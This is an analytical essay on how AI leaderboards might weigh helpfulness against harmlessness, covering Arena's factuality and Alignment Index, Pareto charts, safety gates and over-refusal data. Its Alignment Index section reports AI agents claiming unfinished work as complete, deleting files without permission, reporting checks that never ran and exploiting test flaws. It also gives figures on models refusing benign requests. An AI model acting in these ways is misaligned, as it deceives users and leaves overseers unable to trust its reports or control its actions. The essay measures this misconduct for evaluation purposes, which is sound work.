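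To see any of this, visitors have to open the leaderboard's filters, find the corrections and select factuality, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026). They can turn the factuality correction on or off but can't change the 25% weight, which Arena defends as a balance between the two signals. The method would allow other weights, and Arena has published a chart of how scores change across the full range.

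Arena merged factuality into a rating, but not into its default headline rating. People who quote the top of the chat leaderboard are quoting a preference rating unless they have changed the setting. Arena is therefore a weaker precedent for a merged headline rating than it first appears, although it shows that the calculation works on real votes.

### Agent Arena, an average of separate signals

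An operator can measure much more than votes when people use agents. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks on its agent service, including code writing, research and document creation. About three quarters of the sessions used at least one tool. Users approve or reject the work, complain, and ask for corrections, and the computer returns error messages.

When Agent Arena launched in June, its headline ranking combined five signals:

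| Signal | What counted in the agent's favour |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on a task was approval |
| Praise vs. complaint | The user's messages contained more praise than complaints |
| Steerability | The user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Bash recovery | The agent needed few further commands to get past a command-line error |
| Tool hallucination | The agent didn't try to use a tool that doesn't exist |

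None of the signals in the table measures harmlessness. An agent that helped a user write malicious software could still receive praise, make no command-line errors and do well on every other signal.

Arena assigns models to sessions at random, so a model doesn't get credit just because people with easy tasks chose it. For each of these signals, it compares each model's average result with the result expected from a mix of all the models, usually in equal shares, rather than fitting a Bradley-Terry model. This produces a separate leaderboard for each signal, and Arena then averages them.

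A sixth signal for harmlessness would be simple to add, but a plain average would give it little influence. If one agent were 10 percentage points better than another on each of the five existing signals, the other would need a 50-point advantage on harmlessness to tie. Serious failures are also rare, so agents' harmlessness scores would be close together. The difference between an agent that takes harmful actions in 1% of sessions and one that does so in 3% would change a six-signal average by only a third of a percentage point.

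Arena's original steerability signal sounded reasonable but could reward the wrong thing. It covered only what happened after a user had corrected the agent. In its changelog for 30 September, Arena acknowledged that a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, while one that got things right immediately earned no credit. For example, an agent that needs correcting in 20% of tasks and fixes 80% of those mistakes would score better than one that needs correcting in 2% and fixes half, even though the first leaves four times as many tasks unfixed. The revised signal covers every turn that Arena can judge.

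Bash recovery had a similar fault, since a session without errors earned no credit. On 12 October Arena replaced it with a measure of failures per command, called bash reliability, and many models' positions changed. A harmlessness signal could have the same fault if it scored how well agents repaired the damage they caused rather than how often they caused damage.

On 18 November Arena announced a new Agent Arena Index and revised the definitions of its signals. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), part of the new system, ranked 69 models on 22 November using just over a million sessions. It lists four signals, none of which is alignment: task completion, praise vs. complaint, steerability and bash reliability. The site's menu has a separate entry for Alignment alongside the overall, work, coding and chat rankings, which is weak evidence that the overall index also excludes the alignment signals.

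The Coding Index publishes the separate signals under the combined score, and a model's rank on one signal can differ from its overall rank. Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points overall, but Claude Sonnet 5.5, in third place, was slightly ahead of it on task completion, so Fable's advantage over Sonnet must come from the other signals. Someone who cares mainly about whether the code gets finished might reasonably choose Sonnet, particularly as the median task costs $8.38 with Sonnet and $33.11 with Fable. Arena shows cost next to the index instead of including it in the score.

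### The Alignment Index, a leaderboard of its own

While studying agents in June, Arena noticed that they sometimes left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete. It named this "bluffing" and described it as rarer than openly incomplete work but more consequential. None of the five launch signals was designed to catch it, and a user who believed the agent's claim might well have clicked approve.

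Arena introduced a measure of this behaviour on 8 October as part of the Alignment Index. Arena says the failures it covers include unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Unauthorized actions are those the agent takes without the user's permission. False attribution is crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source. Deceptive completion is claiming to have done work that the agent didn't do. Examples from real sessions include deleting files without permission and reporting checks that never took place.

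The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. Arena names OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers, and says alignment has improved from one generation to the next. Grok's place is open to dispute, since UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that another tester, Gray Swan, caught Grok 4.7 exploiting flaws in its tests 50.9% of the time. UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation* reports that several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

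The order was different on the main agent leaderboard. IT之家 reported that Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first there in the week the Alignment Index appeared, in its "Max" setting, which gives the model the most room to reason. Its sixth place on the Alignment Index may be for another setting, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the difference suggests that combining the two lists could change which model leads.

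How much it would change is hard to judge from ranks alone, and some of the differences may be noise. Splitting 90,000 sessions evenly would give each model about 3,300. That is usually enough for an index to distinguish a model that takes unauthorized actions in 1% of sessions from one that does so in 2%, but not enough to reliably distinguish 1% from 1.3%, so several neighbouring models on the list could easily be tied.

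Arena publicly justifies the index by the need for independent measurement. In its funding announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*, Arena argues that fixed benchmarks stop working once models recognize they are being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use. This is a reason to measure alignment, but it doesn't settle whether the result should have its own leaderboard or count towards the main one.

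There are sensible reasons to keep a new measure separate from the headline rating, at least at first. A new measure with a small sample may need revising, as steerability and bash recovery did, and each revision would disturb the headline ranking. Averaging would also hide rare failures among everyday differences in quality, while a separate list at least makes them visible.

The case Arena made for factuality applies almost unchanged to deceptive completion. Users can't easily check whether an agent ran the tests it claims to have run, so their approval may reward a false report, though nearly all of them would mark the agent down if they knew. If hidden factual errors justify correcting a chat rating, hidden lies about finished work seem to justify eventually correcting an agent rating. Data won't be scarce for long, since a failure that occurs in 1% of sessions would turn up 10,000 times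 in a million sessions.

Merging the Alignment Index into the headline rating would still leave out harmlessness in the sense used for the five invented models. Arena says the index measures how well models act in line with human intent, and the three named failures all concern an agent that misleads its user or exceeds its instructions. An agent that builds a working phishing site on request and truthfully reports what it did commits none of these failures. Under Askell and colleagues' division into helpful, honest and harmless, the index mostly covers honesty, plus the part of harmlessness that protects users from their own agents.

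### What it would take to merge harmlessness the same way

Factuality fits into a preference rating partly because voters and fact-checkers usually want the same thing. Someone who asks a question would rather have a true answer, so adjusting for factuality brings the rating closer to what voters would have chosen with better information. But someone who asks for bomb-making instructions may be fully informed and still prefer the response that provides them, and the people who need protection aren't voting. A harmlessness adjustment would therefore overrule some voters' informed preferences, which makes it hard to call a correction.

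Arena's existing factuality adjustment doesn't also account for harmlessness. A refusal contains no checkable claims, so it ties on factuality with a response that gives accurate dangerous instructions, and it probably loses the vote. The adjustment would penalize the other model only if its instructions were inaccurate.

An operator could still replace factuality battles with harmlessness battles and keep the rest of the composite model, but would first have to find enough of them. If about 3% of prompts are risky, as Chiang and colleagues' filter suggested, a random sample of 130,000 battles would include 3,900 on risky prompts, compared with about 99,000 that contained checkable claims. Matching the factuality data would take a sample of about 3.3 million battles. In many of the battles on risky prompts, both models would presumably refuse or both would answer safely, so the result would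 not show which model was more harmless.

The composite model averages each kind of battle separately, so it can include a small set, but each battle in that set then has a large influence. Suppose an operator has a million preference votes and puts 25% of the weight on a second standard. If that standard is factuality, with 99,000 battles, each battle counts as much as 3.4 preference votes; if it is harmlessness, with 3,900 battles, each counts as much as about 85. A few wrong labels could move a model several places. Arena already finds that its margins of error tend to widen as weight shifts towards the sparser factuality data, and harmlessness data would be much sparser.

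Sampling risky prompts more heavily would help, as would adding prompts from a safety test. But models may recognize test prompts, which is the problem Arena says real-world data should avoid.

Labels are the second difficulty. To decide who won a harmlessness battle, a judge has to know whether the request was harmful as well as whether the response helped with it. Arena's rules for silent responses suggest one way to do the scoring:

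| Request | What the models do | Harmlessness result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | One gives harmful help and the other doesn't | The other wins |
| Harmful | Both give harmful help, or neither does | Tie |
| Safe | One answers and the other refuses | No result, so only the vote counts |
| Safe | Both answer safely | No result |

Under the third row, a model earns no harmlessness points for needless refusals, and it also loses votes for them. If a model like E, which refuses too often, won every decisive harmlessness battle but only 5% of the votes against an ordinary rival, its blended share at a 25% harmlessness weight would be 0.29. That would put it about 160 rating points behind the rival. It would draw level only if harmlessness had 47% of the weight.

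The adjustment depends on labelling requests correctly, and harm is harder to label than truth. Arena limits its fact-checking to claims that are verifiable, unambiguous and objective. Some judgments of harm would pass that filter, such as whether a response contains a working recipe for a nerve agent, but many wouldn't. A fact-checker can't look up whether a question about lock-picking comes from a burglar or a hobbyist, and even Bai and colleagues often disagreed with their own crowdworkers. An operator could restrict the adjustment to clear cases, but that would leave even fewer battles.

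Automated judges would probably do most of the labelling, and they have biases. In a separate study of ordinary response quality, Arena found that language-model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. If a similar bias affects judgments of harm, an operator would need to avoid having a model label responses from its own developer's models, or at least have people check a sample.

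The rule for ties looks like a technicality, but it could matter more than the weight. Take two models that are equally good on safe prompts. On the 3% of prompts that are harmful, the careful one always declines, while the other declines nine times out of ten and gives dangerous help the rest of the time. Assume the careful model loses the vote whenever they differ. It then gets 49.85% of all votes and would be about a point behind on preference alone. With a 25% weight on harmlessness, the result depends on which battles count:

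| Rule for harmlessness battles | Careful model's harmlessness share | Blended share | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every battle, with no difference as a tie | 0.5015 | 0.499 | −1 |
| Count only harmful prompts, including ties | 0.55 | 0.511 | 8 |
| Count only battles where safety differs | 1 | 0.624 | 88 |

The two models' behavior and the published weight are the same in all three rows. When an operator advertises "25% safety", the safety score could have almost no effect on the ranking, or enough to outweigh the gap between first and thirtieth place on Arena's chat leaderboard.

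None of the rules is obviously right. Counting every battle dilutes the difference with thousands of harmless conversations. Dropping ties discards the fact that the second model usually declines too. A model that fails on one harmful prompt in ten then looks as bad against this rival as one that fails every time. The middle rule keeps that information and matches the scoring table above, but the size of the lead still depends on how difficult the harmful prompts are.

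A more elaborate statistical model doesn't remove the choice. *Leaderboards*, by the research-participant recruitment company Prolific, describes its HUMAINE ranking, in which more than 20,000 people judged 27 models. HUMAINE uses a Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, which gives ties their own probability instead of treating each as half a win. With only two models, though, the rating gap depends entirely on the ratio of wins to losses, and ties affect only the estimate of how common ties are. For the careful model and its rival, that would work much like dropping the ties. HUMAINE lets readers compare models by metric and across 22 demographic groups, and Prolific lists its test of how models behave under realistic pressure as a separate Alignment Leaderboard.

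## Can a leaderboard show the trade-off without choosing weights?

An operator can show the trade-off without choosing weights by plotting each model as a point, with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other. Readers can then decide how much of one they would give up for the other, and the plot can still show that some models are plainly worse than others.

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

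One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on both measures and higher on at least one. Model B dominates D because it scores higher on both. Anyone who values both qualities, in whatever proportion, should prefer B on these scores, although D might be cheaper or faster.

The Pareto frontier therefore consists of the models that no other model dominates, here A, B, C and E. They form the upper-right edge of the chart, with D just inside it.

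Dominance depends only on which model scores higher on each measure, so stretching or squeezing either scale doesn't affect it. Adding or withdrawing a third model can't change whether B dominates D either, though it can reverse the order of two models under min-max scaling or average ranks. The frontier can still change, because D would join it if B's developer withdrew B.

### A model that no weighting would choose

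Suppose a new model, F, scores 0.50 for helpfulness and 0.96 for harmlessness. F is on the frontier because the only more harmless model, E, is less helpful. But F beats C on a weighted average only if helpfulness has less than 5% of the weight, and it beats E only if helpfulness has more than 13%. No weight satisfies both conditions, so F never ranks first.

On the chart, all the points with the same weighted average lie on a straight line, and the weight sets its slope. The winner is the first point that a ruler held at that slope touches as it slides in from the top right. The line from C to E passes through 0.97 at F's level of helpfulness, and F is just below it, so the ruler always touches C or E before F. The invented all-rounder with 0.77 and 0.86 had the same problem, but the distance formula could put it first. Neither the distance formula nor the geometric mean puts F first at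 any weight.

A buyer who can tolerate harmful help on at most 4% of harmful prompts has to choose between E and F, and F is much more helpful. That buyer could find F on a chart, but not by looking for the winner under various weights. Splitting requests evenly between C and E would give the same average helpfulness as F and slightly more harmlessness, but most buyers want one model, and few would send customers at random to a model that refuses nearly everything.

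### What the frontier leaves open

The frontier does not rank the models on it. It includes four of the original five, so a reader who has to pick one can rule out only D.

Being on the frontier doesn't mean a model is good, either. E is almost useless but is on the frontier because no model is more harmless, while D, a decent all-rounder, is not. A model that scores higher than every other model on one measure can't be dominated, however badly it does on the other.

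This happens with real models too. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) plots over-refusal against harmful compliance on OR-Bench for 21 open-weight models and stars the ones on the frontier. DeepSeek-R1-7B is on the frontier because it had the lowest over-refusal rate, 0.26%, even though it gave unsafe responses to 29.71% of toxic prompts. Many buyers would prefer Llama-3-8B to DeepSeek, since it gave unsafe responses to only 0.30% of toxic prompts, though it refused 11.12% of benign ones. But Llama misses the frontier because Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both measures, with 0.16% unsafe responses and 0.80% over-refusal.

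Adding measures makes the frontier less selective, because a single strength can be enough to keep a model on it. If D were cheaper than B and the operator added cost as a third measure, D would return to the frontier. If 20 models had scores that were unrelated across measures, an average of 3.6 would be on the frontier with two measures, 7.3 with three and 14.2 with five. A leaderboard that reported helpfulness, over-refusal, unsafe compliance, honesty and cost separately might rule out hardly any models.

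### Trade-off charts in use

Microsoft offers a chart of quality against safety on Azure AI Foundry, its platform for choosing and running AI models. Liu (2025) announced the chart and a safety leaderboard on 20 June 2025 in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*. Liu suggested two ways to use the chart: finding the safest model at a given level of quality, or finding the best-quality model that meets a chosen safety threshold. Neither needs a weight, but the reader has to choose the quality level or safety threshold.

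Microsoft still labels the leaderboards a preview in its current documentation. Customers can plot quality against safety, estimated cost or throughput, one pair at a time. According to the documentation, models near the top-right corner do well on both axes. Customers can also compare up to three models side by side.

Microsoft's chart doesn't need a weight between quality and safety, but each axis has weights within it. Microsoft says quality is an average of accuracy scores on eight datasets, covering subjects such as reasoning, chemistry and coding. Safety is based on the share of HarmBench's harmful requests that succeed, including requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Someone had to decide that chemistry and coding count equally towards quality, and that copyright belongs with chemical weapons under safety. Different choices could move models on the chart and change which ones are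 on the frontier.

Neither axis measures over-refusal. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, and a model can do well on exam questions while refusing safe questions about medicines or locks. Microsoft also uses the easier version of HarmBench, without attack methods, so many points may bunch together on the safety axis. Liu acknowledged saturation as a problem with most safety benchmarks. Microsoft runs HarmBench with the platform's content filters off, so the scores describe the model alone, not the filtered service a customer might deploy.

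*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) more recently charted over-refusal against unsafe compliance for 52 models, using biology questions written by experts. The horizontal axis is the share of 144 benign questions that a model answers, and the vertical axis is the share of 398 dangerous ones that it refuses. This chart has the opposite gap to Microsoft's because it counts a benign answer whether or not it is any good. A weak model could therefore look ideal if it answered the benign questions and refused the dangerous ones.

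The most cautious models in the study were also the ones that over-refused most:

| Model | Benign questions answered | Dangerous questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.3% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | at least 86.3% | 94.9% |

Claude Opus 4.7 is a real counterpart to model F. No other model dominates it, but it lies below the line between the other two, so no weighted average of these scores would put it first. Compared with Opus 4.8, it refuses 0.6 percentage points more of the dangerous questions but answers at least 7.6 points fewer of the benign ones. A reader who sees both numbers can decide whether that trade-off is sensible.

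Over-refusal and safety are barely correlated across whole lists of models. Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a statistically insignificant correlation of −0.10 between the same two kinds of error across 72 models. These results weaken the worry that helpfulness and harmlessness are too opposed to combine. But a list with many poorly calibrated models can show no overall correlation even if the best models face a trade-off. Airavata-7B, for example, refused 40.7% of benign prompts in Al Hasan and Biswas's test and still gave unsafe responses to 11.7% of toxic ones.

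SecureBio, the organization behind the test, calls the trade-off "real but bounded" in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. Most of the benign questions that overcautious models refused were close to dangerous topics, so defining the boundary better might improve both scores.

### How sure is a place on the frontier?

Claude Opus 4.7 leads Opus 4.8 on dangerous questions by two or three questions out of 398. If a slightly different set of questions had reversed that lead, Opus 4.8 would dominate Opus 4.7, which would no longer be on the frontier. A chart that draws the frontier as a sharp line doesn't show how easily some models could lose their place on it.

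A model's place on the frontier can depend on an even smaller margin. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard gives each model a risk score, based on how much dangerous information its responses contain, and an over-refusal score. Of 26 models from 2024 and 2025 in one of its tables, eight are on the frontier. Claude Sonnet 4 is one of them only because its over-refusal score is 5.04%, against 5.05% for OpenAI's o1, which has a better risk score. A single prompt can change the over-refusal score by more than that difference.

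An operator can estimate this uncertainty by resampling its data, a method called the bootstrap. If a safety test has 400 harmful prompts, the operator draws 400 of them at random, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It resamples the votes or prompts behind the helpfulness scores in the same way, then recalculates every model's two scores and the frontier. After several thousand repetitions, the share of runs in which a model was on the frontier is an estimate of the probability that it belongs there.

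The next table shows roughly what this would produce for the invented models with 400 harmful prompts. For simplicity, it treats the helpfulness scores as exact and each model's failures as independent of the other models'.

| Model (invented) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Probability of being on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.55 | nearly 100% |
| B | 0.84 | 0.80 | nearly 100% |
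| C | 0.70 | 0.95 | nearly 100% |
| D | 0.78 | 0.78 | 23% |
| E | 0.30 | 0.99 | 99% |
| F | 0.50 | 0.96 | 72% |

With 4,000 prompts, D's probability of being on the frontier would fall to about 1% and F's would rise to about 98%. E is almost certain to be on the frontier in both cases, so neither a high probability nor a place on the frontier shows that a model is good.

Real models' failures aren't independent. Marshall and colleagues found that cautious models tend to refuse nearly everything that less cautious ones refuse, and more. The operator should therefore score all the models on the same prompts in each draw, which preserves this overlap and usually gives a clearer answer. This requires each model's result on each prompt, not just the totals. Stanford AIMS Lab has released such data for OR-Bench, so outsiders could do the calculation for the 26 older models it covers.

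The results can also guide further testing. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) uses the bootstrap to estimate the probability that an option off the frontier really dominates one on it. It recommends more measurements only when that probability is neither very high nor very low. A leaderboard operator could do the same for frontier membership by running extra prompts on D and F but not on A.

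Resampling accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, but other errors can be larger. Al Hasan and Biswas had two AI judges grade the responses, and the judges agreed closely on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance. A frontier may therefore look different if another judge grades the responses.

The models also change. Marshall and colleagues retested four of them in July 2026, only weeks after the original runs, with the same prompts and grading:

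| Model | Dangerous questions refused, first run | July run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini moved from last of the four to second. The share of benign questions it answered hardly changed, so on this test it became safer with little loss of helpfulness. The model's name stayed the same, but Google had evidently changed the safeguards around it. An operator that publishes a frontier should date every point and retest regularly, or the chart may compare one company's safeguards from May with another's from July.

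### Readers want a winner

A buyer usually needs one model, and a journalist needs something that fits in a headline. "Four of these five models are on the Pareto frontier" doesn't help either of them much. When the Financial Times reported Microsoft's plan to add safety to its leaderboard, PYMNTS covered the story under the headline *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*. If the operator names no winner, readers may pick one themselves using whichever axis is easier to understand.

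The operator can pair the chart with a default ranking and state the rule behind it. Li and colleagues do this on Libra-Leaderboard, which plots safety against capability and ranks models by the distance formula. Scale AI orders its list by risk score and puts over-refusal in parentheses. In its table of 26 older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first, although it refused 21% of benign prompts, more than any other model there. Readers can see this drawback of the default ranking because the over-refusal score appears next to the risk score.

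Adding a default ranking to a chart means choosing weights after all, sometimes under a technical name. RefusalBench, a live table published by appliedscientific, gives each model a score called Youden's J, which is the share of dangerous prompts it refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. Ranking by J gives the same order as a plain average of the share of dangerous prompts refused and the share of benign prompts answered, so the operator should state that the ranking weights the two 50/50.

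Adding the chart lets readers see how much the ranking depends on the default weights. In the running example, an operator using equal weights could list C first and note beside the chart how little extra weight on helpfulness would put B ahead. Readers who disagree with equal weights could then choose B, or set their own weights if the site allows it. It is unclear whether many readers would look past the default.

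Arena already uses this arrangement for price. It keeps an ordinary ranking of agents and also offers a Pareto view of performance against cost per task, which highlights the models that only more expensive ones outperform. Visitors can switch between cheap, typical and expensive tasks, each of which may have a different frontier. Plotting performance against the Alignment Index instead of cost would give them a similar view of safety, at least for the kinds of misconduct the index covers, without changing Arena's main ranking.

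## Should a model have to pass a safety threshold before it is ranked?

Microsoft's chart lets each reader pick a safety threshold. With a safety gate, the operator picks one for everybody. It removes every model whose harmlessness is below a minimum and ranks the rest by helpfulness. Four different minimums give four different winners among the five invented models:

| Minimum harmlessness | Published order |
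|---|---|
| 0.50 | A, B, D, C, E |
| 0.75 | B, D, C, E |
| 0.85 | C, E |
| 0.97 | E |

Model A ranks first with any safety threshold up to 0.55, B from there to 0.80, C up to 0.95 and E up to 0.99. No model passes a higher threshold. An operator who adopts a threshold to avoid weighting helpfulness against safety therefore faces much the same choice when setting it.

A cut-off has some advantages over a weight. Every model on the Pareto frontier wins at some cut-off, including those that no weighted average would put first. Model F, with 0.50 for helpfulness and 0.96 for harmlessness, would win if the minimum harmlessness score were 0.96, and the all-rounder, with 0.77 and 0.86, would win if it were 0.85. A cut-off is also easier to debate in public. Anyone can judge the rule "At most one harmful prompt in four may get harmful help", and many people would find it far too lax.

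Once a model passes the threshold, though, its safety score no longer affects its rank. With a minimum safety score of 0.75, B ranks ahead of C even though B gives harmful help on 200 of 1,000 harmful prompts and C does so on 50. A weighted average would give C some credit for this difference, and strict priority for safety would rank C ahead of B regardless of helpfulness.

The effect of a cut-off also depends on the test. If nearly every model scores above 0.95 on openly harmful requests, as many do on saturated tests, a minimum of 0.90 removes almost none of them. The same minimum on disguised harmful requests might remove half the list.

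### Models close to the line

Suppose a model must avoid giving harmful help on at least 75% of harmful prompts to be ranked, and its true rate across all the harmful prompts it could face is 77%. It should be ranked. But if the operator tests it on only 500 prompts, the standard error of the result is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 500), or about 0.019. That is almost as large as the model's 0.02 margin above the minimum, and the model fails about 13% of the time. A model with a true rate of 73%, which should fail, passes about 17% of the time.

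An error of one or two points in a safety score moves a weighted average by only a fraction of that, but it can decide which model ranks first if models must pass a safety threshold. B scores exactly 0.80, so with a threshold of 0.80 it would pass or fail almost by chance.

The operator can allow for chance by using a confidence bound, but has to decide whether to admit models whose results are inconclusive. It can admit a model only when the test shows with 95% confidence that its true rate is above the minimum, or exclude a model only when the test shows with 95% confidence that its true rate is below the minimum.

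| Rule, with a minimum of 0.75 | Safe responses needed out of 500 | True rate 0.77: wrongly excluded | True rate 0.73: wrongly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the minimum on the test | 375 | 13% | 17% |
| Admit only if confidently above | 392 | 75% | 0.4% |
| Exclude only if confidently below | 359 | 0.2% | 74% |

The strict rule suits a test of help with mass-casualty weapons, where wrongly admitting even one model could do great harm. The lenient rule is probably fairer for a test of rude jokes. Using more prompts reduces errors under any rule. With 2,000 prompts, both error rates in the first row fall to about 2%.

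If a model that fails can retest on fresh prompts and needs only one pass, the model at 0.77 will almost always pass eventually, but so will many models that shouldn't. The model at 0.73 has a 60% chance of passing at least one of five tests. A developer could get the same benefit by submitting five slightly different versions of one model and releasing the one that passed. A better policy is to run more prompts on every model near the threshold, whether it passed or failed the first time, and pool all the results. Doubling the test to 1,000 prompts would cut the two error rates to about 6% and 8%.

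These figures leave out disagreements between AI judges and changes in developers' safeguards, either of which can also reverse a result. In the biology test by Marshall and colleagues, a minimum of 60% would at first have admitted GPT-5.5 and excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro. By July it would have done the reverse.

### What a gate rewards

A safety threshold gives a developer just below it a very strong reason to improve. With a minimum of 0.75, A's developer must raise its harmlessness by 20 points for it to be ranked. If that lowers A's helpfulness by less than 8 points, A ranks first. A weighted average with a moderate weight never rewards such a specific change as much.

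Other developers have less reason to care about safety. C's developer could let harmful answers rise from 50 to 250 per 1,000 without penalty, and any helpfulness gained in exchange would count in full. A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.60 gets no credit because it is still below the threshold. If developers responded only to the ranking, their models would end up scoring just above the threshold.

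That is a prediction from the rule, not an observed effect, and developers have other reasons to make their models safe, including the law, their customers and their reputation. Random error in the test would also lead some of them to aim above the minimum. A developer who wants a 95% chance of passing a 500-prompt test with a minimum of 0.75 needs a true rate of about 0.78.

### Limits in both directions

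China has written numerical gates for AI services into official standards. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the country's national committee for cybersecurity standards, tells companies how to assess a service before they file it with the regulator. It sets these limits on the model's responses:

| Test | Minimum sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|
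| Questions that probe 31 listed risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of responses free of all the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last row matters most for a leaderboard. E passes any harmlessness minimum up to 0.99, but a 5% limit on refusing safe questions would presumably remove it. Limits like this also help with real models. On the OR-Bench prompts in Al Hasan and Biswas's study, a 5% limit on each kind of error would exclude DeepSeek-R1-7B for unsafe responses and Llama-3-8B for over-refusal, but keep Qwen-2.5-7B.

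Having two limits also gives a model two chances to fail by bad luck. A model that, on average, wrongly answers 4% of the forbidden questions and wrongly refuses 4% of the permitted ones meets both refusal limits, but it would fail at least one of them about 28% of the time if tested on 300 questions of each kind.

The Chinese rules are less automatic than their numerical limits make them appear. A company may assess its own service, and if it fails some provisions, TC260 lets it conclude that it has "partially met" the requirements, provided it explains why. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard that followed from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, has been in force since 1 November 2025. Its main text requires the 90% limit, but the 95% and 5% limits appear only in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text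 requires services to refuse obviously extreme questions and attempts to induce illegal content, and to answer everything else, without giving a rate.

The listed risks also go far beyond harm in Askell and colleagues' sense. They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image, alongside discrimination, breach of privacy and the promotion of terrorism. The questions a model should not refuse must cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so a service can't pass by avoiding politics. An operator elsewhere could adopt the two-sided design without the list of risks.

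### A minimum for each kind of harm

A single harmlessness score can hide a complete failure on one subject. If 20 of 400 test prompts ask for help with chemical weapons, a model that helps with all 20 and none of the others scores 0.95. C has that score, which would easily pass a minimum of 0.85.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars, catches this by letting a car's worst safety score limit its star rating. Its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) scores cars separately on safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Five stars will normally require 80% in every area, four stars 70%, and so on down to 40% for one star. Even a car that reaches every five-star threshold gets only four stars if a crash-test result is red, the worst colour, for a body region such as the driver's head or chest.

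A leaderboard could set a minimum for each category of harm, but categories with few prompts give unreliable results. Suppose a model is safe on 95% of prompts in each of ten categories. If it had to pass at least 18 of 20 prompts in each, it would fail at least one category more than half the time. An operator would do better to set minimums only for the few most dangerous categories and write many more prompts for those.

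Using several levels also makes the effect of a cut-off less abrupt. Under Euro NCAP's normal thresholds, applied to both helpfulness and harmlessness, B would get five stars, C and D four, A two and E none. If A's developer raised its harmlessness from 0.55 to 0.60, A would gain a star, but it would still fail a single threshold of 0.75. However, more levels mean more thresholds that a model can narrowly miss. C has exactly the 0.70 it needs for four stars, and B has exactly the 0.80 it needs for five.

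Euro NCAP deals with cars that narrowly miss a threshold partly through a compensation rule, which it introduced mainly to make ratings more stable. A car may use up to five spare points from one area to make up a shortfall in a neighbouring one. Under the normal thresholds, a car that scored 83 for crash avoidance and 78 for crash protection could still get five stars if its other scores were high enough. Euro NCAP's other reason for the rule is that technologies in neighbouring areas sometimes address the same crashes. This reason doesn't apply to AI models, since more helpfulness does nothing to prevent harmful answers and may make them worse.

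Two other Euro NCAP practices would work well for a model leaderboard. Euro NCAP raises its minimums in stages, so five stars require 60% for safe driving in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 80% after that. A leaderboard that announced higher minimums in advance would give developers who already meet the current ones a reason to keep improving. Euro NCAP also monitors false alarms and aggressive steering interventions on the road, and it may withhold a car's rating if drivers would find them unacceptable, which is similar to limiting over-refusal in a model.

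The protocol still weights crash protection at 50%, safe driving and crash avoidance at 20% each, and post-crash safety at 10%. But Euro NCAP uses these weights only to choose the best cars of the year, and the star rating depends on the minimums.

### What Arena already excludes

Arena already removes models from its main list for reasons other than safety. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a newer wording of Arena's policy last dated April 2026, requires a model to be publicly available, receive a minimum number of votes, be the developer's own, and stay accessible for 30 days after launch. If a developer tests one version on the site before release and then releases a different one, Arena removes the model from the list until it can evaluate the released version.

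The newer wording still has no safety condition. The rules are meant to ensure that a score describes a model people can use. Arena also reserves a general right to retire models, which presumably covers dangerous ones, but the examples it gives are lost access, newer versions, and rivals that are both cheaper and better.

A safety gate would require some changes to this procedure. Under Arena's policy, once it starts testing a public model, it can't pause or stop, and it will publish the score at the end. A safety test would therefore have to come before the voting. A gate would still need the existing rule about changed versions, preferably extended to later changes in a model's safeguards.

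Exclusion would also remove information that readers want. If A disappeared from the list, a company that already used A could no longer see how much helpfulness it would lose by moving to B. It might not learn that A had failed a safety test, because models leave Arena's list for many other reasons. People would also go on using A, because a leaderboard can't withdraw a model from sale, and removing a popular model may send its users to another ranking.

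The operator can hide the excluded model A's row but should at least keep the votes on A, since they help to show how B, C and D compare with one another.

### Caps and warning labels

An operator can penalize an unsafe model and still show it. With a minimum of 0.75, these are some of the choices:

| Treatment of A | Published order |
|---|---|
| Exclude it | B, D, C, E |
| Rank it below every model that passes | B, D, C, E, A |
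| Bar it from first place | B, A, D, C, E |
| Add a warning | A (with warning), B, D, C, E |

A warning loses no information, but it leaves A in first place, and a journalist who quotes the ranking may omit the warning. Putting A last changes the headline but also ranks A below E, a nearly useless model. Barring A from first place keeps the headline and most of the order sensible. This works less well when several unsafe models are near the top, because all but one of them stay close to their old rank. A broader version would bar unsafe models from the top ten.

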